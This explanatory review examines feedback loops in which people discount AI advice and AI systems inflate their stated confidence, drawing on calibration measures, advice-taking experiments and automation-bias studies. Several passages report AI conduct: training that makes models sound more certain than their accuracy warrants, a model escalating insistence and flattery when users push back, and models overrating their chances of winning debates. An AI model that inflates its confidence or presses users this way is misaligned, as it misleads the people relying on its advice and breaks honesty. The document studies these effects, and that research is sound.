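# Overcompensation spirals between people who discount AI advice and AI that overstates its confidence

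## The two corrections and the ideas needed to follow them

An overcompensation spiral is a feedback loop in which a person gives an AI system's advice less credit than it deserves, the AI compensates by stating more confidence than the evidence supports, and the person notices and gives the advice even less credit. The AI states its confidence in its answers either as a number ("85%") or in words ("almost certainly").

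In a simple invented example of the loop, a hospital buys a diagnostic aid that shows a percentage beside each suggestion. The percentages are accurate, so the aid is right in 70% of the cases it marks 70%. One doctor has a low opinion of such software and reads 70% as about 60%, so good suggestions go unused. The vendor sees this in its usage records. For the next version, it leaves the diagnostic model alone but changes the display to show 85% for the same cases. For a few weeks, the doctor discounts the new figure out of habit and arrives at about 70%, which is correct. But suggestions marked 85% are still right only 70% of the time. The doctor decides that the vendor exaggerates and soon reads 85% as 60% at most. The doctor's discount has grown from 10 points to 25, and the vendor would have to show about 97% to offset it again.

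Experiments have shown each half of this loop separately. People can learn to discount an AI whose confidence exceeds its accuracy, and design choices, training and conversation can each raise an AI's stated confidence. No published experiment seems to have let people and an AI adapt to each other's confidence, so the spiral is inferred from these separate findings.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) is the closest real counterpart to the invented doctor. In the study, medical doctors each worked through 30 written cases with advice from a simulated assistant whose confidence figures were calibrated by construction. After each case, they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and the assistant's was right, doctors with low trust kept their own answer 68% of the time, compared with 40% otherwise.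 Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the assistant's misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Some scepticism was reasonable, since doctors working alone got 74% of cases right and the assistant got about 71%. But the assistant's confidence ranged from 50% to 95%, so doctors who distrusted all its advice would reject the strong suggestions along with the weak ones. In some conditions the assistant responded to low trust by adding an explanation, but its confidence figures stayed calibrated throughout, so the study does not show a spiral.

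### Measuring confidence against outcomes

An adviser is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of ten predictions made at 70% confidence. A calibrated model gets seven right, and a model that gets only four right is miscalibrated at that level. Inflation means stating more confidence than a calibrated adviser would. The vendor's second version inflates its confidence by 15 percentage points.

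Real systems state many different confidences, so researchers often summarize the record in one number, the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose the vendor's second version marks 100 cases 85% and gets 70 right, and marks another 100 cases 60% and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.075. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used this measure for neural-network classifiers, and it remains common, though it has known faults. The result depends on the number of bins. Because the gaps are absolute, an AI that understates its confidence by 15 points scores the same as one that overstates it by 15, so the measure cannot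 by itself reveal inflation. A model can also score perfectly without skill. Pavlovic gives the example of a model that answers "cat" at 70% to each of ten pictures, seven of which show cats. Its calibration error is zero even though it cannot tell a cat from a toad.

Percentages are also an awkward scale for describing how much someone discounts advice. Going from 89% to 99% takes much more evidence than going from 50% to 60%, though both are ten points. Log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, fix this. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes about 0.85 and 85% about 1.73. The invented doctor starts out by halving the log-odds, which turns 70% into 60%, 85% into 70% and 90% into 75%. After seeing the outcomes, the doctor keeps less than a quarter of the log-odds. The 97% comes from this larger cut, since it is roughly the figure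 that the cut reduces to 0.85, or 70%. The scale has no top, so an adviser who has reached 97% can still go to 99%, and then to 99.9%. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) describes how people reinterpret an AI's confidence as a straight line on this scale.

The Brier score judges each statement against what happened. It is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. An answer given at 70% scores 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. For an aid that is right 70% of the time, this averages 0.21. If the aid shows 85% for the same cases, the average worsens to about 0.23, and if it shows 60%, to 0.22. This is no accident of the numbers. If the true chance of being right is p and the stated confidence is x, the expected score is

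p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

and the adviser controls only the second term, which vanishes when x equals p.

A scoring rule is called proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists the Brier score among the strictly proper rules, meaning that every other statement does worse in expectation. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that plain right-or-wrong marking is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. Under that marking, the aid has an expected penalty of 0.30 whether it shows 70%, 85% or 99%. Since the rule neither rewards nor penalizes this inflation, any other pressure, even a slight preference among listeners for advice that sounds sure, can determine whether the aid inflates its confidence.

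### Keeping one's own estimate and rereading the figure

Sceptical listeners may discount advice or mark down its stated confidence, and the two habits often go by the same name. Discounting advice means moving less toward it than its accuracy warrants. Researchers usually measure this movement with the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, divided by the full distance between the two. If a doctor puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees an AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 30%, the doctor has moved 10 points out of 40, a weight of 0.25. Marking down confidence means taking a stated confidence to mean a lower one, such as treating "90%" as 75%.

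Either can happen without the other. A doctor may believe the 90% and still keep the original diagnosis, because the doctor examined the patient and the aid had only the notes. A colleague may read the 90% as 75% and still adopt the suggestion, because the alternative was only 50% likely to be right.

Experiments differ in which habit they can detect. Li and Steyvers asked people to judge whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour among moving dots, when in fact the colours were equally common. Participants had no useful estimate of their own, so their answers reflect only how they read the AI's confidence. Most studies of advice instead collect people's first answer to a question, show them the advice and record any change. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people adjusted their response only about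 half the time. Someone who keeps their first answer in such a study may distrust the AI's stated confidence, or may already feel sure of that answer.

The distinction matters because marking down can be correct. When the invented doctor reads the inflated 85% as 70%, the doctor is correctly adjusting for a misleading display. Only the last 10 points, from 70% down to 60%, are a mistake, and the doctor was already making it before the vendor changed the display. These 10 points are the residual discount, the part of the markdown that is not a response to the adviser's record and remains when the adviser is honest. An honest display could in time recover the 15 points lost to inflation, but there is less reason to expect it to recover the other 10, since the adviser's record did not cause them.

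People can discount advice based on an adviser's record only if they can see that record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant still persuaded people 48% of the time, and the consistently right one did no better, at 38%. A doctor who never hears how the patient fared may therefore never make the second, larger markdown, and the vendor's 85% would keep having its intended effect.

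### Opposite errors with machine advice

Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Automation bias is the error of following a machine's incorrect advice despite having evidence that would have shown it was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis. As an example of the opposite error, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode a combat system that had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, and shot the airliner down in 1988.

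Kahn and colleagues tried to count both errors in a single task. Young, university-educated people from nine countries, and 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, decided whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer. In the public sample, people followed wrong advice in 9.0% of the easier rounds with AI advice and rejected correct advice in 45.1%. For the cadets, the figures were 3.9% and 44.4%. The gap between the two errors is probably smaller than these figures suggest. If about half of the rounds carried correct advice, 45.1% of all rounds would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count of rejections appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so they had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues also note that keeping an answer may reflect confidence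 in it rather than distrust of the system.

One person can reject good advice and follow bad advice on the same afternoon, as the doctors in *Adjust for Trust* could when their trust rose and fell. If a display shows higher confidence for all of the machine's advice, people become more likely to follow both the good and the bad. Whether that helps depends on how often the machine is right when it and the person disagree.

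### Where the AI's correction can happen

A designer can make the correction by adjusting the confidence displayed, without changing the underlying model. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous, with help from an image classifier that was right 94% of the time. Some saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were less confident than its record justified. Others saw calibrated probabilities, which were close to certainty on most images because the classifier was so accurate. The rest saw only its verdicts. Accuracy was identical in all three conditions, but only the people who had seen the original probabilities were better calibrated when they later worked alone. A designer may therefore have a good reason to display less confidence than the model's accuracy justifies.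 Vodrahalli and colleagues instead raised the displayed confidence to offset people's underuse of advice, using a method they described as unsuitable for practical use.

Training can raise a language model's expressed confidence without anyone intending it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers commonly use to finish a language model. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices so that people don't have to judge every answer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted reward, and they may repeat the cycle with new comparisons. If the reward model favours answers that sound certain, the language model will drift toward sounding certain. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their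 Own Responses* (2026) cites findings that reward models often favour high-confidence answers, correct or not, and that this stage of training significantly degrades calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but that adding a proper scoring rule to the reward improves it. Because training can inflate confidence before anyone uses the model, the inflation need not be a response to users' doubts, and it is as likely to start a spiral as to continue one.

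The remaining place a spiral could arise is within a conversation, where a model's replies can grow more insistent as a user objects. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4, now an old model, to choose a clothing brand for investment. The harder they challenged its recommendation, the more forcefully its replies defended it, with added statistics, apologies and flattery. The study shows escalating persuasion, but it did not measure stated probabilities. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) did measure them, though no human took part. Models' average estimate of their own chance of winning rose from about 73% to 83% over a debate, even though only one side can win and well-calibrated estimates would average 50%. Not all models become more confident as a conversation continues. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift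 in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence on open-ended questions fell from about 87% to 78% over five turns, while the overall averages for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed.

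## How much people discount advice, from people and from machines

Most of what researchers know about discounting comes from the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, called the judge, first estimates a quantity, such as the weight of a person in a photograph. The judge then sees an advisor's estimate and gives a final answer, often with a bonus for accuracy. Suppose the judge first says 140 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 150. The judge has moved 10 of the 23 pounds toward the advice, so the weight of advice is about 0.43. If the person actually weighs 164 pounds, the judge's error has shrunk from 24 pounds to 14.

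*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results on how far people move toward advice, from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way. The description of the adviser mattered most. People moved 32% of the way when it suggested low-quality advice (from a novice, for instance), 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high-quality advice. Participants' age, gender and the individualism of their culture made no detectable difference.

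The true figures may be lower. The pattern of results suggests that some studies in which people gave advice little weight went unpublished, and a standard correction for this lowers the 48% figure to 41%. The usual scoring also raises the average by treating people who move away from the advice as if they had ignored it.

Bailey and colleagues conclude that the perceived quality of advice, rather than its accuracy, determines how much weight people give it. This is plausible, since most such experiments describe an adviser's quality rather than showing a track record. But the evidence on accuracy is thin, because they could establish how accurate the advice was for only 35% of the results and left accuracy out of their main analysis. Few of the studies recorded how confident the adviser was, so these weights are of little use for judging how people respond to stated confidence. They do show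 how much people discount advice before the adviser has a track record.

### What holding back costs

Researchers usually compare these weights with a benchmark of 50%. Two people's independent guesses often err in opposite directions, so averaging them cancels part of the error. Suppose the judge's errors have variance s² and the adviser's have variance a², the errors are independent, and neither person tends to guess too high or too low. A judge who gives the advice a weight of w can then expect a squared error of

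(1 − w)²s² + w²a²

which is lowest when w = s²/(s² + a²). For an equally good adviser, the best weight is 0.5. The average judge, at 0.39, loses little by falling short of it, since the expected squared error is only about 5% above the minimum. But an adviser whose errors are typically half as large deserves a weight of 0.8. A judge who stays at 0.39 with that adviser ends up with about twice the squared error that was achievable. Discounting is cheap among equals and expensive when the adviser is much better, which is what the makers of AI aids hope their products will be.

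### Why people hold back

*Social information use and social information waste* (Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021) reports the same tendency in several other kinds of experiment, including games in which players could copy one another's choices. In the review, 45 studies clearly showed people making too little use of what others knew or did, and about four showed the opposite. Participants generally made good use of new evidence when it didn't come from other people, so a general reluctance to change one's mind does not explain the pattern.

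A common explanation for discounting advice is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's. This fits evidence that people take more advice when they know little about a subject or find the question hard. But Morin and colleagues describe experiments in which people still discounted advice when they couldn't see the reasons behind their own estimate. In some, people revised an earlier estimate without seeing the cues that had led them to it. In others, experimenters told participants that a stranger's estimate was their own, and the participants gave it too much weight.

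In the experiments with false labels, people gave an estimate more weight just because they believed it was their own, which suggests that they simply overrate themselves. The results are also evidence against anchoring, in which people's later estimates shift toward any number they have already seen. Anchoring would have the same effect no matter whose estimate people thought the number was.

People may also discount advice to protect themselves from being misled. If so, they should be warier of advice given to them directly than of information they pick up by watching others. Morin and colleagues found hints of the reverse in one experiment, where participants were more likely to follow their predecessors' advice than to imitate their behavior. They note that nobody had tested the idea directly. Bailey and colleagues discuss a milder version, in which people weigh the risk of bad advice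 more heavily than the benefit of good advice, and so treat a mediocre adviser much like a poor one. The small gap between the 32% and 37% weights is consistent with this.

Discounting advice can also be rational. Morin and colleagues discuss a model by Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman in which people who believe they are more reliable than others are right to discount conflicting opinions, because the disagreement is itself evidence that the other person is mistaken. The model does not explain why people would believe this on a subject where nobody has special knowledge. Any one participant may have good reason to, but participants cannot on average be more reliable than their peers. When a whole group gives its peers' opinions a weight well below 50%, at least some members are making a mistake.

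The 50% benchmark does not apply to advice from an AI. A doctor who knows more about the patient than the AI does may be right to give its advice a weight of 0.2, while a user may be right to give a weight of 0.9 to an aid that is far more accurate than they are. But people who overrate themselves would do so with any adviser, even an honest one, so their overrating is a likely source of the residual discount.

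### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have suspected since the 1950s that people resist advice from machines in particular. In 1954, Paul Meehl reported that clinical experts were sceptical when told that simple statistical formulas could predict better than they did. The term "algorithm aversion" became popular after a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, either their own or another participant's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average, and they were more forgiving of human mistakes.

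Dietvorst and colleagues found that people reacted harshly to a machine's errors, which is part of how people learn from an AI's record. Participants who had not seen the model perform chose it at least as often as they chose the human forecaster. Yet other researchers often cite the paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*.

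To test whether people distrust algorithms whose track record they haven't seen, Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice under different labels. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. They also gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). A group of 119 researchers, many of them specialists in judgment, predicted that people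 would favour the human advice on attraction.

In another experiment, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88% picked the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between an algorithm and themselves. Participants also rated their own estimate as more trustworthy than another participant's, even though they had not yet made it or seen the information they would base it on. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be a preference for one's own judgment, as in the experiments with human advisers.

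People who show algorithm appreciation can still give algorithms too little weight. In a follow-up with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human advice as one randomly chosen person's guess and the algorithm's advice as based on the guesses of 314 people. Participants gave the single guess a weight of 0.24, when it deserved about 0.5, and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34, when it deserved almost 1. Although they gave the algorithm more weight, they discounted it far more heavily relative to what its advice was worth.

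Logg and colleagues asked 301 members of the public and 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government, to make one weight estimate and three forecasts about business and world events. The professionals relied little on advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm. The two groups' forecasts were similarly accurate with human advice, but the public's were more accurate with algorithmic advice.

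The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a later meta-analysis that explains why studies of machine advice disagree so often. The meta-analysis separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to act on it. Bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI advice. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, though less so when the decision seemed remote or had little to do with them. Guessing a stranger's weight is a remote decision, which may be partly why Logg's participants showed no preference for human advice.

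MIT Sloan, the business school, reports on a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, which found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which covers 440 results from 76,142 people, found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It argues that such resistance changes quickly and often depends on how researchers measure it.

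### Advice from language models

Recent studies of language models are similarly mixed. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed reasoning questions with either a language model or another person. They followed the model 83% of the time and the person 65%. Another of their experiments suggests that this depended little on a track record. In the first conversation, before the model had one, it persuaded 56% to 80% of the participants it disagreed with, depending on the group. Those participants had been about 91% sure, on average, of their answers to such questions. The instructions called the model only "an advisor", so its arguments probably mattered more than any label. People also got only about half of the questions right, so giving up an answer was often reasonable.

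People can say they trust an AI's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic, but donations did not differ across the three groups. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that participants asked for AI advice much less often when they earned money for correct answers.

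Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, measured the weight of advice directly. Their 69 participants played city managers who forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. They made a first forecast, saw a recommendation and then made a final forecast. The researchers fixed the recommendations in advance and only labeled them as coming from an organization's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. On average, participants gave the organization's AI a weight of 0.38, the personal AI 0.41 and the expert 0.44.

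That looks like a slight preference for the human, but a different calculation reverses it. Liu and Sinchaisri also fitted one weight per source across all the forecasts, which gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the first forecast. By this measure, the weight was 0.65 for the organization's AI and 0.55 for each of the other two. The uncertainty around these figures is wide, and participants met the sources in a fixed order and on different tasks, so the experiment cannot establish which source people trusted more. By either measure, people kept a substantial part of their first forecast.

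People also do not necessarily give more weight to advice from a source they prefer. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) describes two experiments in which people forecasting world events first chose an adviser. They tended to choose one that combined human and algorithmic input, but they revised their forecasts no differently whichever source they chose.

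### When professionals follow wrong advice

These studies mostly concern good advice that people underuse. Experiments on automation bias test whether people follow bad advice, often by planting mistakes in the advice they give professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, an older model). For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

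Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. The physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Because only half of the second group's cases contained errors, the drop on those cases was probably about twice the average drop.

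The trial may nevertheless overstate automation bias. It had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the correct suggestions that only the first group saw in those three cases. Even a physician in the second group who spotted and ignored every planted error would have lacked that help.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, down from 79.7%, and very experienced ones rated 45.5% correctly, down from 82.3%. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*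 (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate with or without the AI label.

Other studies report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they count it differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue images. They switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold in only 67 of them. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 out of all 560 assessments. But an expert can make this error only when they are initially right and the AI is wrong, which may not have been the case in most of those assessments.

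### Under-users and over-users in the same group

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports how often physicians rejected good advice and how often they accepted bad advice. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, and then gave a final answer, making 736 decisions in total. In 171 of these, the physician was at first wrong and the model was right, and the physicians passed up the correct answer 61 times (35.7%). In another 48, the physician was at first right and the model was wrong, and the physicians gave up their correct answer for the bad advice 17 times (35.4%).

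The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. If they had accepted all of the model's answers, it would have reached 87.5%, but they would have given up all 48 correct answers that the model contradicted. If they had followed the model only when it was right, their accuracy would have been 94%. Judged by average accuracy alone, there is good reason to make a model more persuasive when it is more accurate than its users, but not when it is no better than they are. The assistant in Srinivasan and Thomason's study, for example, was about as accurate as the doctors it advised.

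The physicians' reactions to the citations suggest how such a push would work. When they thought at least one source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice 76.9% of the time, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But they resisted wrong advice only 34.8% of the time when they thought a source supported it, compared with 92% when they saw no support. The researchers did not randomize the citations, so other features of the questions may explain part of the difference. Still, the physicians accepted both right and wrong answers more often when they thought a source supported them, and they might do the same if the model stated higher confidence in every answer.

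People also differ in how much they discount advice. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, participants gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.45 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it outright), with a standard deviation of 0.37. Many participants must have been far from the average, some close to 0 and others close to 1.

Liu and Sinchaisri saw a similar split when participants had to type a code to see the personal AI's advice. Over ten such rounds, 20 of the 69 participants never saw the advice and three saw it every time. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 28 people never saw it, 12 saw it once and 29 saw it both times. If everyone had been equally likely to look, about 34 people would have seen it exactly once. Raising the AI's stated confidence to suit the average participant would not reach the people who never looked, and would give those already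 inclined to adopt the advice even less reason to question it.

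## How people learn to mark down stated confidence

People who keep using an AI can compare its stated confidence with how its answers turn out, and learn to mark inflated figures down. If they only undid the inflation, the vendor would have no shortfall in trust to make up. A spiral requires them to discount by more than the inflation, either because some of the discount they started with remains or because they learn to subtract more confidence than the AI added.

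### Four kinds of AI confidence

Li and Steyvers isolated this learning in their experiment with moving dots. Their 200 online participants each completed 50 trials in a session of about nine minutes. After judging each of the AI's answers, they immediately learned whether it was right, and they earned a cent for each correct judgment. The AI was right half the time, so someone who always accepted its answers would score about 50%.

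Each participant saw one of four kinds of AI, which differed only in the confidence they attached to right and wrong answers.

| AI's confidence | Typical figure when right | Typical figure when wrong | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
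| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants at first accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and still accepted 92% of its right ones.

People found the reversed AI much harder to learn because it gave lower confidence figures with its better answers. Of the people who saw it, 44% failed to learn, meaning they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers correctly. Fewer than 15% failed with each of the other kinds of AI. On average, those who failed with the reversed AI ended up ignoring its confidence altogether. Unlike people who mark confidence down, people who ignore it will not trust the AI more if a vendor shows them higher figures.

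### How each outcome changes the reading

Li and Steyvers describe a person's reading of the AI's confidence with a straight line on the log-odds scale:

perceived log-odds = b + w × stated log-odds

The intercept b is the person's baseline trust. When the AI states 50%, the stated log-odds are 0, so the person's reading depends only on b. The slope w is the person's sensitivity to the stated figure. Someone who takes every figure at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. The hypothetical doctor, who at first halved the log-odds, had b = 0 and w = 0.5.

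Both numbers change after each outcome. The error is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the probability that the person had given it of being right. Then

new b = b + (learning rate for b) × error

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × error × stated log-odds

Li and Steyvers estimated separate learning rates for right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, the average rate for b was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. For w, it was 0.05 after a wrong answer and 0.55 after a right one.

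Suppose a participant starts with baseline trust b = 0.62, the average in this group, and sensitivity w = 0.55, a typical starting value. The AI names a colour with 70% confidence, which is 0.85 in log-odds. The perceived log-odds are 0.62 + 0.55 × 0.85 = 1.09, or about 75%, so the participant accepts the answer. The answer is wrong, so the error is −0.75. Baseline trust falls by 0.46 × 0.75, or 0.34, to 0.28. Sensitivity falls by 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.85, or 0.03, to 0.52. The next time the AI states 70%, the participant reads it as 67%.

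The same mistake would have lowered b, the participant's baseline trust, by 0.30 if the AI had stated 50% confidence and by 0.40 if it had stated 90%, because the participant would have been more surprised at 90%. Confident mistakes therefore reduce baseline trust the most. Right answers at high confidence mostly raise w, so people who lose trust in the AI overall can still learn to pay closer attention to its stated confidence.

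In the experiment, average b for the overconfident AI fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the 50 trials, while w rose to about 2.8. Those values turn a stated 60% into 32%, but a stated 80% into 88%. Participants had learned to mark low figures down and high figures up, which was the right direction for this AI because its stated confidence in wrong answers clustered around 50% and rarely reached 80%.

That pattern made their task easier than the invented doctor's. Someone using the best possible cut-off could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, so almost every outcome was informative. The doctor has to notice that answers marked 85% are wrong 30% of the time instead of 15%. An honest adviser would get seven or fewer out of ten such cases right about 18% of the time by chance. Over 40 cases, an honest adviser would get 28 or fewer right only about 1% of the time.

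### Whether people subtract too much

The participants who saw the overconfident AI corrected for most, but not all, of its inflation. With their final values of b and w, the reading passes 50% at a stated confidence of about 66%, whereas the best cut-off was about 75%. They also erred towards trusting the AI, accepting 19% of its wrong answers and rejecting only 8% of its right ones. People who saw the standard AI had similar error rates (18% and 10%), so by the end the inflation had almost no effect on how often people made each mistake.

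But these participants had little reason to be sceptical. On average they began by reading a stated 50% as about 65%, and they had no estimate of their own to defend. The experiment shows how people learn from an adviser's record when they start with almost no residual discount.

Other experiments suggest that people often correct too little. *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022) illustrates the problem with two classmates who both scored 70% on a maths test. Anna had thought she got everything right, while Emma had expected 60%. Anna now says she is 90% sure she can solve a new equation, and Emma says 70%. Someone who corrected for Anna's past overconfidence and Emma's underconfidence would ask Emma.

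In the experiment, 60 people watched pairs of fictitious advisers answer questions, 120 for each pair. They also saw the correct answers and regular summaries of the two advisers' accuracy and confidence. They then placed 60 bets on questions where the advisers disagreed. Stanciu and Fiser predicted that people would correct for each adviser's past overconfidence or underconfidence, then side with whichever adviser was more likely to be right. The choices did not support this prediction, although confident advisers had more influence only when they were also calibrated. People seem to have noticed that one adviser's confidence was less reliable without working out how much to trust each of that adviser's statements.

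People may also be slow to revise their view of an AI's overall accuracy. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed data from 240 people who used an AI for grammar, travel and image questions. After seeing each outcome, participants reported how likely they thought the AI was to be right in future. In 67% of trials, the report did not change. On average, reports moved about half as far as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The reports that did change moved by nearly the full amount, but Biswas and colleagues caution against treating this as a separate, near-perfect kind of learning. Some participants may also have changed their minds slightly without bothering to change their report.

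### When outcomes come late or never

Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when outcomes are delayed or missing. Seeing outcomes made a large difference in two experiments by Jones and colleagues with their reliable and unreliable assistants. The last conversation was about a question the participant was unsure of. Among participants who had seen the outcomes, the assistant persuaded 95% of those it had advised correctly four times and 61% of those it had misled four times. Among those who had not seen the outcomes, the figures were 90% and 89%.

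Most people in these experiments trusted the assistant at first and lost trust only when they saw it fail. Even those who saw it fail every time rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the assistant to mislead them. A user who notices inflated confidence may similarly be unable to tell whether the model is poorly calibrated or the vendor is deliberately exaggerating.

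People rarely get such prompt feedback in everyday use. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes besides bad advice, and historical or personal questions may never be settled.

Confident advisers can also discourage people from looking for feedback. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, had people guess strangers' weights from photographs with help from advisers whose confidence averaged either 95% or 30%. When participants saw the true weights, they gave low credibility ratings to advisers who had been confident and wrong. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. The more confident the adviser, the less interested people were in buying the adviser's track record.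 Overstated confidence could therefore delay the point at which people learn to discount it.

Until people discover that an AI's stated confidence is unreliable, they let it guide them even when it is misleading. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with a high, medium or low confidence label, and could change their own answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label fitted the AI's answer (high on a right one or low on a wrong one), but by only 2 points when the label was misleading.

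High-confidence labels on wrong answers made people more likely to abandon a correct answer of their own, and low-confidence labels on right answers made them much more likely to keep a wrong one. These effects partly follow from the design, since anyone who trusts high-confidence advice and ignores low-confidence advice will do well on one set of puzzles and badly on the other. The two sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order.

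Fregosi and colleagues do not mention giving participants feedback on whether the answers were right, yet participants rated the AI as slightly more useful when its confidence labels fitted its answers (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). They may have sensed some of the mismatches from their own knowledge of the puzzles. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain how this could work. An adviser who contradicts an answer people are sure of is probably wrong, so people can judge advisers by agreement, giving more weight to the questions they feel surest about.

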